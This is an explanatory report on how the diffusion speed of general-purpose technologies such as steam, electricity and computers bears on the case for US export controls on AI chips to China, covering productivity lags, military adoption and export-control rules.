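# How the speed at which general-purpose technologies spread shapes the case for AI export controls

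## What are general-purpose technologies, and why does their speed matter to export controls?

A general-purpose technology has many uses across many industries, keeps improving, and prompts further inventions. Steam power, electricity and the computer are the usual examples, and many writers now add artificial intelligence (AI). Since October 2022 the United States has restricted the sale to China of the advanced chips that AI runs on. Whether those restrictions are worthwhile depends partly on timing. Holding a rival back by a year or two may matter little if AI takes decades to change economies and armed forces, as electricity did, but it could matter a great deal if AI changes them within a few years.

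In early December 2026 the argument centred on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI. *Recursive Self-Denial*, a Rhodium Group research note published on 2 December by Reva Goujon and Ben Reynolds, treats it as a spectrum. At the modest end, AI companies have for years used AI to write code and tune the operation of chips. At the far end, models would build their successors with no human help, which Goujon and Reynolds consider not yet possible but perhaps near. They ask whether full self-improvement would give the front-runner "a decisive lead in the AI race" or whether its effects would "play out gradually over time", a question that divides Washington. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and many advocates of tight controls think the United States has a window of months in which to use its lead in computing power. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker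 Nvidia, plays self-improvement down as another step in normal development. Both companies have a financial interest in the answer, because Nvidia sells the chips and Anthropic competes with the Chinese firms that would like to buy them.

The question of timing predates the excitement about self-improvement. Around the start of the second Trump administration, *US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors*, a brief from the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), placed a question about "timelines and predictions" at the center of the policy debate. Electricity enters the debate as an analogy. In *The five most important debates in AI right now*, Lee and Thompson (2026) present the case for selling chips to China roughly as follows: people who expect a "machine god" will think the race is about who builds the best model, while people who see AI as a normal, though transformational,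 technology will think it is about infrastructure and adoption.

### What makes a technology general-purpose

*Engines of Power* (Ding and Dafoe, 2021), a study of how general-purpose technologies affect military power, takes three defining traits of these technologies from the economic literature.

One trait of a general-purpose technology is that engineers can keep improving and adapting it for a long time. Another is pervasiveness, which means it has many kinds of use as well as many users. Screws are used in almost every industry, but they don't qualify because they do the same job, fastening, in all of them. The remaining trait is that the technology makes complementary inventions worthwhile, which is the main reason its benefits can be slow to arrive. A factory owner who replaced a central steam engine with an electric motor saved very little energy. The large gains came after factories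 removed the shafts and belts that had carried power from the central engine and gave each machine its own motor. People had to work out that arrangement, improve the machine tools to suit it, and pay for the rebuilding.

The computer has all three traits. Within armed forces alone, it kept improving, forced changes in how units were organised, and came to be used in battle simulation, logistics and weapons control. Aircraft also improved continually, and air forces that took up strategic bombing found that aircraft benefited from complementary inventions. But Ding and Dafoe leave them out because aircraft propulsion has a limited range of applications. They note that people speak of the electrification or computerisation of an army but have no such word for aircraft engines.

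Scholars disagree about whether aircraft qualify, and Ding and Dafoe acknowledge that the boundary is fuzzy. Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey's *General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Application and Controversy* uses six characteristics and a broader class, which includes railways and the three-masted sailing ship because a technology with a single use can still affect a whole economy. Stricter scholars recognise only two or three cases since the Industrial Revolution. The economic historian Alexander Field has objected that the felt-tip pen is "general-purpose" too, to which Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey reply that a pen has close substitutes and electricity has none. They see the difference as one of degree, and think a technology can become general-purpose over time. The electronic computer clearly did not qualify in 1950 and clearly did by 1990, but there is no obvious date when that changed. Hydrogen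 fuel cells had much of the potential but never became efficient enough to spread.

According to *AI and the Economy* (2026), AI meets all three conditions for a general-purpose technology. It has applications in nearly every sector, its capabilities grow with computing power, algorithms and data, and it makes further inventions possible in fields from medicine to manufacturing. Both camps in the chip dispute could accept this, because the label doesn't imply how fast AI will spread. Bekar and colleagues deliberately define general-purpose technologies by their technical characteristics and not by their economic effects. They also point out that newer theories don't require productivity to slump or surge after such a technology appears. An argument that AI will spread slowly therefore has to rest on the record of earlier technologies, and on whether the things that slowed them down will slow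 AI too.

### Chips, training, inference and weights

A current AI model is a very large collection of numbers, and building or running one mostly means multiplying grids of those numbers together. An ordinary processor is good at long chains of varied instructions, but a graphics processing unit (GPU), originally developed for drawing images, suits AI far better because it performs thousands of simple calculations at once. The processing power these chips supply is called compute, and it is the usual measure of the AI contest between the United States and China. Rhodium Group projects that in 2027 the United States will have at least six times as much compute as Chinese firms can use.

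Training uses compute to build a model. Developers run huge amounts of text, images or other data through the model and repeatedly make small adjustments to its numbers to improve its outputs. For a leading model, this can take many thousands of chips and last for months. Inference uses compute to run the finished model, to answer questions or carry out tasks, and continues for as long as the model has users. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo et al., 2026) identifies both as sources of the rising demand for chips.

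Training and inference make different demands on a chip, so a control can hinder one more than the other. Nvidia's products for China, described in the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), are an example. After the US government restricted two of its best chips in October 2022, Nvidia made versions for China in which the links between chips carried 400 gigabytes a second instead of 600. Slower links hinder training most, because thousands of chips have to keep exchanging results. A later model for China, the H20, had fewer processing cores but fast memory, and Nvidia optimised it for inference.

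A model's weights are the numbers produced by training. They contain what the model has learned, and anyone with a copy and enough chips can run it. A company may keep its weights private, share them in a limited way, or let anyone download them, which makes the model "open-weight". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that nobody can recall weights after publication. This complicates any attempt to hold a country back by withholding chips. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes how organisations that could never train their own model can download a small one and run it on conventional servers. However, serving a large model to millions of people still takes a great many chips.

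### What an export control is

An export control is a legal requirement to get a government licence before sending a listed item to certain countries or users, or giving them access to it. It need not amount to a ban. The main American statute, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, covers "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military applications. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, keeps the list of controlled items. Whether an exporter needs a licence depends on why the item is listed and where it is going (Congressional Research Service, *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips*, 2026). The law also covers foreign-made goods with more than a minimal amount of American content. A separate register, the Entity List, names foreign firms and people to whom exporters may not send controlled goods without a licence.

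Much then depends on how officials treat the applications. The H200, for example, was Nvidia's second-best AI chip when President Trump agreed in December 2025 to let the company sell it to China. Before that deal, BIS reviewed applications to export it there under a "presumption of denial", which some lawyers regard as effectively a ban. On 15 January 2026 the bureau began judging applications case by case, with a laboratory test in the United States before shipment. Exporters still needed a licence, but their chances of getting one had improved.

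A foreign company can use a chip that never crosses a border by renting time on it in someone else's data centre. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), which uses "super intelligence" to mean AI, sets out the bureau's aim of treating such remote access in the same way as physical shipments. The rule took effect on 19 November 2026. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, the rule requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China. It also extends licensing to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for many American-owned operations there. Controls have also begun to cover AI models. The American Action Forum, a policy institute,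 notes that in 2026 the administration restricted foreign access to Anthropic's most advanced models.

### Four time spans that people confuse

How long an export control must last to be worthwhile depends on which kind of speed one is considering, and people who argue about "the speed of AI" often mean different kinds. Large language models, the type of AI behind chatbots, illustrate four of them.

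A capability arrives when someone first has it. For a chatbot that converses fluently on almost any subject, the usual date is November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. But a release date only approximates arrival. Lee and Thompson point out that the leading laboratories keep their best models for internal use, so outsiders, including foreign governments, may not know when a capability arrived.

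Then a rival has to reproduce the capability. The time this takes, called the imitation lag, has been short for language models. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* puts advanced open-weight models only several months behind the best proprietary ones. This compares open models with closed ones, not China with the United States, so it is a rough guide to how far one country trails another. It does suggest how long anyone has to wait to download a model of similar ability.

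The adoption lag is the time between a technology becoming available in a country and people there using it widely and well. An American insurance company could have opened ChatGPT in the week of its release. To settle claims with a language model, the same company has to connect it to its records, decide who is responsible for its mistakes, and redesign the jobs of the people who did this work. Falling prices help. *The Open-Weight Paradox* cites Stanford University's AI Index for the finding that the cost of running a model as good as GPT-3.5, the one behind the original ChatGPT, fell more than 280-fold in the two years to October 2024. But the company still has to make these changes when models are cheap, just as factories still had to remove their shafts and belts when electric motors were cheap.

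Finally, substitution means that a rival replaces controlled imports, here the chips that AI models run on, with its own products. *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, reports a projection by the research firm TrendForce that Chinese suppliers will hold 50 percent of China's AI chip market in 2026. Market share does not measure quality. It can rise because Chinese chips have improved, because Washington has refused licences, or because Beijing has discouraged purchases of American products, as it did by raising security concerns about the H20 after the United States had approved its sale. The Congressional Research Service traces China's substitution effort to a 2014 plan for a world-leading chip industry by 2030, and dates the tightening of American controls from 2018.

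These spans can differ greatly for a single technology. A Chinese laboratory might match an American model within months, while firms in both countries take decades to reorganise around it and Chinese chipmakers take a different number of years to replace Nvidia's chips. A short imitation lag therefore doesn't show that adoption will be fast. Chip controls aim mainly to lengthen the imitation lag. They can also slow adoption in China by making inference scarce, and they may speed up substitution by giving Chinese firms a stronger reason to buy domestic chips.

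Recursive self-improvement matters so much in the dispute because it might avoid most of the adoption lag. An AI company can use its models to build better models without waiting for insurers or armies to change their habits, because only the AI industry has to adopt the technology. The resulting models would not necessarily change the world outside the laboratory as quickly.

### The two simple positions

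The simplest case for export controls is that AI may soon give whoever leads a decisive advantage, so even briefly delaying China could determine who gets it. On this view, the United States should keep China from obtaining advanced chips or using them remotely while the US still leads in compute.

Supporters of selling to China argue that AI will spread gradually, as electricity did, and that the advantage will go to the country whose technology the rest of the world builds on. They conclude that the United States should keep supplying China, because stopping would shut American firms out of a market and push Chinese firms to develop replacements sooner.

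## How long did steam, electricity and computers take to raise productivity?

Steam engines took about 80 years to have much effect on British productivity, and electricity took about 40 years in the United States. Computers took between 15 and 45 years, depending on which computer the count starts from. These delays are the main historical reason for expecting AI to spread gradually. Electricity is the best documented of the three, because engineers of the time wrote at length about what happened inside factories. Economists measure productivity either as output per hour of work or as total factor productivity, which compares output with labour and capital together to pick up improvements in how firms combine the two.

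### From one steam engine to a motor on every machine

Until the late nineteenth century, most factories ran on a single steam engine or water wheel. Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, reconstructs the arrangement from engineering journals. The engine turned metal shafts, about three inches thick, that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Leather belts linked these to shorter shafts, and more belts ran down to the machines. The shafts and belts turned from morning to night, even when few machines were working, and by various estimates they used a third to three-quarters of the engine's power. If a main shaft broke, every machine in the room stopped. Machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, regardless of the order of the work.

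Thomas Edison began selling electricity in 1882, and a factory probably first used an electric motor to drive machinery in 1883. Early adopters usually replaced the steam engine with a motor and kept everything else. In 1895, one motor in the basement of a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, drove 1,200 looms through the old pulleys. Replacing only the engine suited mills that needed power from a distant waterfall and workshops whose small steam engines wasted coal. But cheaper power couldn't lower total costs much, because energy made up only about 0.5 to 3 percent of production costs.

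In the 1890s some manufacturers divided their machines into groups, each driven by its own motor through a short shaft. General Electric's works in Schenectady, New York, had 43 motors arranged this way. One department could now shut down while the others ran, or work overtime without turning the others' shafts. Coal use typically fell by 20 to 25 percent, but the saving was small relative to total costs. Greater flexibility in factory layout mattered more. A firm called Keating Wheel, for example, built a factory with six wings at right angles to the main building, which would have been very difficult to power by belt.

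Putting a motor on each machine, or "unit drive", got rid of the shafts altogether. It seemed wasteful at first because each motor had to handle its own machine's heaviest load, so a plant might need five to seven times as much motor capacity as when one motor drove a group of machines. But manufacturers could now arrange machines in the order of the work, run cranes overhead where the belts had been, light the room properly, and extend the building without rehanging shafts. F. B. Crocker, a professor who collected manufacturers' reports, told engineers in 1901 that output often rose by 20 or 30 percent with the same floor space, machinery and workers.

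Crocker's figures came from early enthusiasts, so they may be too favourable. *Gains from factory electrification* (Damron, 2025) provides a better test, using state records of individual North Carolina factories between 1905 and 1926. Well-run mills might have electrified first, so Damron followed the same cotton mills over time. Those that electrified raised their output and productivity relative to those that did not. They used more capital and energy, but that explained little of the increase in output per worker. The gains did not come from better products or night shifts either. This fits Devine's account, in which the gains came from reorganising production, although Damron's records cover what mills used and produced, not how they laid out their floors.

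### Why factories waited

According to Atack and Bateman's *Power in manufacturing*, electric motors made up just under 5 percent of the horsepower in American manufacturing in 1899 and 55 percent in 1919. Devine's figure for 1919 is 53 percent. He uses the same number of motors but treats the engines that drove factories' own generators differently when calculating the total. By 1929 the share was about 80 percent.

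The horsepower figures are a poor guide to how many factories had been redesigned. They include motors that turned old shafts as well as motors bolted to individual machines, and unit drive inflates them because it needs so much more motor capacity. Nobody collected national figures on unit drive, but Devine infers from engineers' debates, machine-tool design and the supply of power that it became the main form of electric drive only after the First World War. A General Electric engineer was still recommending group drive for many uses in 1926, and a shoe factory in Maine kept a motor-driven line shaft until 1962.

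Paul David, an economist at Stanford University, made this delay famous in a 1990 article, "The Dynamo and the Computer" (a dynamo is an electric generator). *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*, a newsletter piece, describes how he used electrification to explain why computers had so far done little for productivity. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) restates the argument. It says the main obstacle was that manufacturers already owned serviceable buildings and machinery designed for steam or water power, which were unprofitable to scrap. Electrification therefore had to wait for new plants, which firms built in large numbers in the 1920s, when conditions for investment were favourable.

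Electrification also depended on changes in other industries. Toolmakers had always built machines to run off a belt. By 1904 several of the largest lathe manufacturers had adapted 30 percent of their range for individual motors, but a 1928 textbook still described building the motor into the machine as only a trend. Factories also needed a supply of electricity. In 1909 they generated their own for 64 percent of their motor capacity, which many small firms could not do. In 1919 utilities supplied the electricity for 57 percent of motor capacity, after steam turbines and larger networks had lowered prices. Some utilities also provided technical help. Detroit Edison offered to lend manufacturers motors and do the engineering work free of charge.

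In Damron's records, factories near a hydroelectric plant were more likely to electrify, but only within about 30 kilometres of it. Corporations were more likely to electrify than partnerships or sole owners, probably because they could raise the money more easily. Steam-powered factories switched more readily than water-powered ones, whose owners had already invested in their sites. Electricity could therefore be profitable for the mills that had it while much of the industry went without. Some of the delay in the national figures thus came from slow adoption rather than slow gains after adoption.

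When the gains arrived, they were large and broad. According to David and Wright, total factor productivity in American manufacturing grew by less than 1 percent a year for about three decades, then by more than 5 percent a year between 1919 and 1929. Growth accelerated in 13 of the 14 main groups of industries. Such a broad improvement suggests causes that many industries shared, and David and Wright think there were two, the new factory layouts and a change in the labor market. Mass immigration from Europe had ended, and real industrial wages were 50 to 70 percent higher after 1920 than a decade earlier. Employers became choosier about whom they hired, kept workers longer and had a strong reason to use them well, which the new layouts made easier.

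Crafts (2001), in *The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective*, uses an estimate from David and Wright's comparison of industries that the spread of electric unit drive contributed about 2.4 percentage points of the 5.3 percent annual growth. That is a very large effect for one technology, but less than half of the surge that people usually cite as the delayed effect of electricity.

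### Steam was slower and computers were probably faster

James Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769, but Britain did not get as much power from steam as from water until 1830. *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (Crafts, 2003) reports that even then, steam engines made up only about 1.5 percent of the country's capital. Water power was cheap, and early engines burned a great deal of coal. Work that took 30 pounds of coal with a Newcomen engine took 12.5 pounds with Watt's and about 5 with the high-pressure engines of the mid-nineteenth century. High-pressure engines did not pay in textile mills until engineers invented a better boiler in the early 1840s.

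Steam contributed most to British productivity growth in the third quarter of the nineteenth century, when its contribution included the railways. Crafts puts the lag at about 80 years, compared with 40 for electricity, and attributes it to the time people needed to understand what steam could do when science was still primitive. Even in 1870, mining and cotton textiles used almost half of all steam power, while farming and most services used hardly any.

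Computers seemed to be repeating the pattern in 1987, when the economist Robert Solow remarked that "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics". David answered that it was too early to look for the gains. David and Wright later found that computers had spread about as far through the American economy by the late 1980s as electricity had through American manufacturing by the start of the twentieth century. In 1979 computers provided less than 1 percent of the services that American businesses got from their durable equipment.

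Productivity growth then picked up. American output per hour in private business grew by about 1.5 percent a year in the first half of the 1990s and about a percentage point faster in 1995–98. Crafts thinks the real puzzle is why economists had expected a larger effect sooner. In the estimates he uses, computers, software and communications equipment added about 0.7 percentage points to annual growth from 1974 to the mid-1990s, already more than steam added at its peak. They added over twice as much in the late 1990s, though part of that increase may have come from the economic boom. The comparison also somewhat favours computers, because statisticians adjust their prices for improvements in quality and nobody has done this for steam engines.

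### Newer technologies arrive sooner, but countries use them unequally

The lags seem to be getting shorter, from 80 years to 40 and then perhaps less, but three cases in two countries are thin evidence. Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn looked for a more general pattern in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), which covers 15 technologies in 166 countries between 1820 and 2003, including steamships, railways, electricity, cars and the internet. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention. The delay varied greatly between countries and technologies, and was shorter for newer technologies. Later estimates by Comin and Martí Mestieri range from more than a century for steamships to less than ten years for the internet.

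For most countries, nobody recorded when a technology first came into use. Comin and Hobijn inferred the date from how use grew afterwards, such as growth in the amount of electricity a country generated. Use normally rises steeply at first and then more slowly. A country that started late follows the same curve later, while one that uses the technology sparingly has a lower curve, so they could use the bend in the curve to tell a late start from light use. The method assumes that the underlying curve has much the same shape everywhere.

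Comin and Hobijn's "adoption lag" is the time between a technology's invention and its arrival in a country. It does not include the slow reorganisation of firms that follows.

In *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (2018), Comin and Mestieri distinguish when a technology reaches a country from how intensively the country uses it. Over two centuries, poor countries narrowed the gap with rich ones in how soon technologies reached them, but fell further behind in how intensively they used them. Differences in arrival help explain why incomes diverged in the nineteenth century, and differences in intensity explain much of the divergence in the twentieth. Comin and Mestieri measure the gap in use better than they explain what caused it.

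David and Wright describe how Britain electrified late but quickly. Parliament set up a central electricity board only in 1926, most of the national grid was built between 1929 and 1933, and by the end of the decade British manufacturing was about as electrified as American manufacturing. As a follower, Britain could copy a mature technology without repeating the pioneer's mistakes. Yet its manufacturing productivity grew by only 1.9 percent a year between 1924 and 1937, three times the rate before 1914 but well short of the American surge. To explain the gap, David and Wright point to differences in management and schooling. American high schools were turning out workers who could follow instructions and learn a succession of routines, while Britain's apprenticeships were declining without an adequate replacement.

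This can support arguments both for and against export controls. A rival may catch up quickly in access to a technology, as Britain did, and still gain less from it for reasons unrelated to access.

### Why the statistics can dip before they rise

Some of the lag may come from how productivity is measured. In *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021), Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson note that a new general-purpose technology requires firms to invest in things like redesigned processes and retrained staff. National accounts record the time workers spend on these investments but miss most of what that work creates.

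A hypothetical firm has 100 workers who produce goods worth 100 a year. It buys a new technology and for two years assigns ten workers to redesigning how the firm operates. Sales fall to 90, so measured output per worker drops by 10 percent. The workers are still producing 100 a year, but 10 of that is better ways of working rather than goods. In the third year the ten go back to making goods, and because the firm now works better, sales reach 105. Measured output rises nearly 17 percent, from 90 to 105, while the real improvement is from 100 to 105. Measured productivity therefore dips and then climbs past its starting point, roughly in the shape of a J.

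Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied the idea to American data, using stock-market values to estimate how much hidden investment came with each dollar firms spent on equipment. After adjusting for the hidden investment that came with computer hardware and software, they estimated that total factor productivity was about 16 percent above the official level at the end of 2017. The estimate relies on investors having valued those hidden assets roughly correctly.

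Flat productivity is therefore weak evidence that a technology is having no effect. Firms may still be reorganising to use it, or they may be wasting their money on it, and the two can be hard to tell apart until the gains have had time to appear.

### How far the precedents carry over

Historians choose the cases after the fact, which creates a selection problem. In a 2008 paper, Alexander Field reviewed the published lists of general-purpose technologies and asked whether economic history needs the concept at all. Ding and Dafoe, who do use the concept, quote his description of it as one of the discipline's "most successful memes". David and Wright share some of his doubts, remarking that history may be too short to hold as many revolutions as the longer lists contain. They also suspect that some entries are offshoots of others. Lists of successes also leave out candidates that disappointed,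 such as hydrogen fuel cells, so they are a poor guide to how the next candidate will fare.

Even electricity, the usual example, seems to have done less for productivity outside the United States. Cristiano Ristuccia and Solomos Solomou (2014) compared the use of electricity in manufacturing in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Japan, and found no general boost to productivity from its spread in the early twentieth century. Sergio Petralia later defended general-purpose technology theory with evidence from the 1920s that American counties which adopted electrical and electronic technologies more heavily went on to grow faster. This strengthens the case that electricity helped growth in America, the one country where the effect was already clear, but it doesn't show that other countries could expect the same. Britain seems to be an intermediate case, with a real but much smaller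 acceleration. The American surge of the 1920s is probably closer to the best case than to the typical one.

The length of each lag also depends on when counting starts. The table measures each lag to the date when the larger productivity gains began: about 1850 for steam in Britain, and 1919 for electricity and 1995 for computers in the United States. The dates for electricity come from Ding and Dafoe and from a chronology in Devine's *An Historical Perspective on the Value of Electricity in American Manufacturing*.

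| Technology | Early start | Usual start | Late start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam | Newcomen's engine, 1712: about 140 years | Watt's patent, 1769: about 80 years | Improved boiler, early 1840s: about 10 years |
| Electricity | Dynamo, 1871: about 50 years | Electricity on sale, 1882: about 40 years | Steam turbines in power stations, 1900: about 20 years |
| Computers | First commercial machines, 1951: about 45 years | Microprocessor, 1971: about 25 years | IBM personal computer, 1981: about 15 years |

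None of these start dates is wrong. The later ones mark when the technology became good or cheap enough for ordinary users, which is arguably when their delay began. The end point can vary too. Crafts's working paper has steam taking about 80 years, while the published version, *Steam as a general purpose technology* (2004), puts its peak effect about a hundred years after Watt's invention. The length of AI's delay depends just as much on the dates chosen. Someone who counts from the first trainable neural networks of the late 1950s could argue that the long wait is already over, while someone who counts from ChatGPT could argue that it has barely begun.

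David defended the comparison between electricity and computers for years, including in *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution*, against sceptics who thought the two had little in common. But he never used it to predict timing, and in *Computer and Dynamo* he stressed that the path from one technological regime to the next depends on events along the way. He and Wright said more bluntly that the history of electricity gave grounds for patience about computers, but did not prove that a productivity surge would come and gave no evidence of how fast computers would spread from then on.

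The causes of the delay are more useful to know than its length, because readers can check whether each one applies to AI. Electricity could not spread until power stations and transmission lines were built. AI needs data centres, but it reaches most offices in rich countries through computers and networks they already have. Factory owners kept buildings that suited steam, and firms have similar reasons to keep old software and settled procedures, even if software is cheaper to replace than a factory. AI can also help firms adapt to it, as electric motors could not, by writing the code that connects it to their records. This should shorten that part of the work. Deciding who is responsible for AI's mistakes and persuading staff to work differently may take as long as they did with earlier technologies.

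## How long did electricity and computers take to become military advantages?

Armed forces adopted these technologies about as slowly as factories did. The Royal Navy had a usable radio network roughly 25 years after the discovery of radio waves, and electricity did not spread through most branches of armed forces until the Second World War, some 70 years after the first practical generators. Computers took about 45 years to become a military advantage, counting from the first military machines to the Gulf War of 1991. Some single applications took much less time. Britain needed only about five years to turn an idea for radar into the air-defence system it relied on in 1940.

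### A theory of slow military change

*Engines of Power* applies economists' findings about general-purpose technologies in industry to armed forces, with military branches in place of industries. Ding and Dafoe predict that such a technology will change military power through many applications, most of them undramatic. Computers, for example, process data for targeting, supply, codebreaking and much else, and nobody can say early on what the total effect of so many uses will be. Nuclear fission, by contrast, gave armed forces little beyond bombs and ship reactors.

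They also expect a large indirect effect, because a technology that makes a whole economy more productive lets a country build more and better weapons, even if its military never uses the technology. They cite Michael Beckley, who analysed hundreds of battles and wars between 1898 and 1987 and found that countries with more productive economies fought more effectively. They expect both effects to come late, because each branch needs its own complementary inventions, trained people and reorganisation.

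From this, Ding and Dafoe derive what they call the industrial dependency hypothesis, that a general-purpose technology favours armed forces "that can draw from a robust industrial base" in that technology. Civilians have far more uses for electricity than soldiers do, so most of the engineers and improvements will be in civilian industry. A navy that buys one generator abroad has not adopted electricity in their sense. To keep adopting it in ships, forts and signal units, the navy needs electricians and equipment that only a large civilian industry can supply.

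The study tests the theory on military electrification from the mid-1800s to the end of the First World War, using engineers' trade journals, officers' writings and archives. It compares Britain, which had a strong electrical industry, with Russia, which had a weak one. Russia was also poorer and worse organised in general, which could explain any gap between the two, so the study makes the same comparison for submarines. Submarines arrived in the same period and disrupted naval warfare at least as much as electricity did, but they were not a general-purpose technology. If Russia lagged badly in electricity and much less in submarines, its general backwardness would be a poor explanation for the gap in electricity.

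### What electricity did for armies and navies

Militaries used electricity for searchlights, telephones, radio, and circuits for aiming and firing guns. In the dreadnought, the new battleship of the period, electrical instruments and communications let one control position direct all the heavy guns at long range. Contemporaries had expected an electric super-weapon. In 1911 an American magazine predicted that by 1950 guns would have given way to "howling elements clashing under man's direction". Even Bradley Fiske, a US naval officer with more than 130 inventions, wrote in 1904 that radio had "no military usefulness whatever", though Russian operators jammed the radios of Japanese battleships that same year.

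The evidence for the indirect effect is weaker. Britain started the First World War with 154 aircraft and was building 30,000 a year by the end, and Ding and Dafoe credit cheap electricity with surges of this kind. But American manufacturing productivity didn't surge until the 1920s, after the war, and large government orders would have raised aircraft production even without new factory layouts. The Second World War fits better. By then unit drive was standard, and American industry built more than 250,000 aircraft, more than Britain and Germany combined. However, the United States also had more workers and more oil, and its factories weren't being bombed, which may also explain its higher output.

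Ding and Dafoe studied the delay by tracing when particular applications entered service, when armed forces first used them in war, and when they became standard.

| Application | First in service | First use in war | Wide use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio at sea | British fleet, 1900 | Russo-Japanese War, 1904–05 | Royal Navy's "patchy global network", 1914 |
| Radio in aircraft | 1916–18 | First World War, with very poor results | German air force, 1938 |
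| Electric firing of naval guns | Royal Navy, early 1870s | First World War | Half the British battle fleet, 1914 |

The German physicist Heinrich Hertz demonstrated radio waves in 1888. Radio became standard at sea 26 years later and in the air 50 years later, but aeroplanes did not exist until 1903, so 35 years is a fairer figure for aircraft. Ding and Dafoe get a longer lag by treating the electrically driven machine guns of the Vietnam War as the army's late adoption of electric firing. That comparison is strained, because those guns used a motor to do something quite different. The naval dates are sounder and suggest a lag of at least 25 years in the best navy of the time.

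Much of the delay came from concerns about authority and a shortage of skills. The US Navy could have used radio from 1899 but took about fifteen years to integrate it fully. Captains had been used to making their own decisions at sea, and senior officers saw that radio would let officials on shore give captains orders. By one account that Ding and Dafoe quote, it took the First World War, several acts of Congress and orders from President Wilson to force the change. Electricians were also scarce. Fiske proposed a military corps of them in 1890, but the United States didn't form one until 1898, when it recruited volunteers during the war with Spain. Britain had no unit devoted to maintaining electrical equipment until it created the Royal Electrical and Mechanical Engineers in 1942.

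Demand for electrical power on British warships kept growing for decades. A first-class British warship of the 1880s carried three generators of about 16 kilowatts each. After the Second World War a single new generator supplied 1,000 kilowatts, and by 1960 electrical equipment accounted for 30 percent of the cost of a British warship.

### Did a strong electrical industry decide who gained?

The US armed forces depended on civilian industry. Shortly before the First World War, the army paid its electrician-sergeants about $40 a month. Civilian employers paid about $100 for similar skills, so the army struggled to keep its electricians. American coastal forts ran on direct current while commercial utilities were moving to alternating current. The army eventually adopted the civilian standard because of the cost of maintaining a separate system.

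Russia tried hard to electrify without such an industry. Its armed forces sponsored research, trained scientists, subsidised manufacturers and tested equipment. They excelled in one narrow field, electric mines, and Japan sent a delegation to the Russian navy's mine school in 1877 to learn about them. But until 1930, Russia generated less electricity per person than Britain had in 1910, and its engineers bought high-voltage transformers and measuring instruments abroad. When the First World War cut off those imports, Russian factories could not make replacements, even with help from a war industry committee.

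At Tannenberg in August 1914, one of the two main Russian armies had 25 telephones and a handful of Morse machines. Its signallers lacked the equipment and training to encrypt their messages, so the Germans could read Russian marching orders. The Germans captured about 100,000 men. Two specialists cited by Ding and Dafoe, one a former US Army signals chief, attribute the defeat largely to "an almost total lack of signal communication". But the Russian commanders also coordinated poorly and had outrun their supplies, so better telephones might have saved fewer men than the specialists' explanation implies.

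Russia came closer to matching Britain in submarines. It entered the war with 18 diesel-electric submarines, some of them as good as any abroad, and had launched the first submarine minelayer in 1912. In the Baltic, British submarines sank 15 merchant ships in total, and Russia's Bars-class boats sank eight in 1916–17, but Britain had sent only a small part of its submarine fleet there. Submarines also depended on electricity, since they ran on batteries under water, and Ding and Dafoe acknowledge that Russia's dependence on Germany for diesel-electric engines was one of its boats' main weaknesses. The pattern still supports their argument, because a small group of experts could make one weapon work, while electrifying an army took thousands of ordinary technicians whom Russia did not have.

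The Russian case is also the closest example in this history to an export control. Losing access to foreign components did lasting damage because Russia had almost no industry able to replace them. The case is therefore much weaker evidence of how a cut-off would affect a country with a large industry of its own.

### The projection to the 2050s

Ding and Dafoe date the current wave of AI to the early 2010s, when researchers made breakthroughs in deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks. They write that if AI follows electricity's timeline, its gestation could last until around the 2050s. They think people who forecast a military transformation within ten or twenty years confuse fast progress in a technology with fast adoption by armed forces.

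Ding and Dafoe's projected date comes from adding electricity's 40-year lag in American factories to the early 2010s. If they had used the military lags in their own evidence, the date would fall in the late 2030s, based on the Royal Navy's 26 years for radio, or in the 2080s, based on the 70 years or so that electricity took to spread across armed forces as a whole. They note that waiting times may have shortened since. They also stress that they studied a single technology, in a different era of military competition, and that AI systems can act autonomously, which electric motors could not. An AI system that can do a technician's work might ease the shortage of skilled people that held Russia back. The projection, first made in 2021, before ChatGPT, is best read as an illustration of how long "gradual" can be.

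### Computers before and after the Gulf War

Armed forces were among the first customers for computers. Britain used Colossus to help break German ciphers in 1944, and the US Army paid for ENIAC, completed in 1945, to calculate artillery firing tables. By the early 1960s the American air-defence network SAGE was using computers to combine radar reports and direct interceptors. Few people foresaw how widely computers would be used. Ding and Dafoe mention a late-1940s US Commerce Department survey that estimated about 100 mainframes would meet the country's needs.

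Those early machines filled rooms and did one job each. Transistors, invented in 1947, and then integrated circuits made electronics small and tough enough for weapons. That is why Ding and Dafoe link precision warfare more to the transistor than to nineteenth-century electricity. American aircraft dropped laser-guided bombs in Vietnam from 1968. In 1972 such bombs brought down the Thanh Hoa bridge, which had survived hundreds of earlier attacks.

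Most people first saw what the combination could do in 1991, when an American-led coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait with about six weeks of bombing and a 100-hour ground campaign. Stealth aircraft hit command centres in Baghdad with guided bombs, radar aircraft tracked vehicles on the ground, and troops crossed featureless desert using satellite navigation. Many troops carried commercial receivers because the army had too few military ones, as the industrial dependency hypothesis would predict. Yet less than a tenth of the bombs and missiles coalition aircraft used were guided, compared with about two thirds in the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

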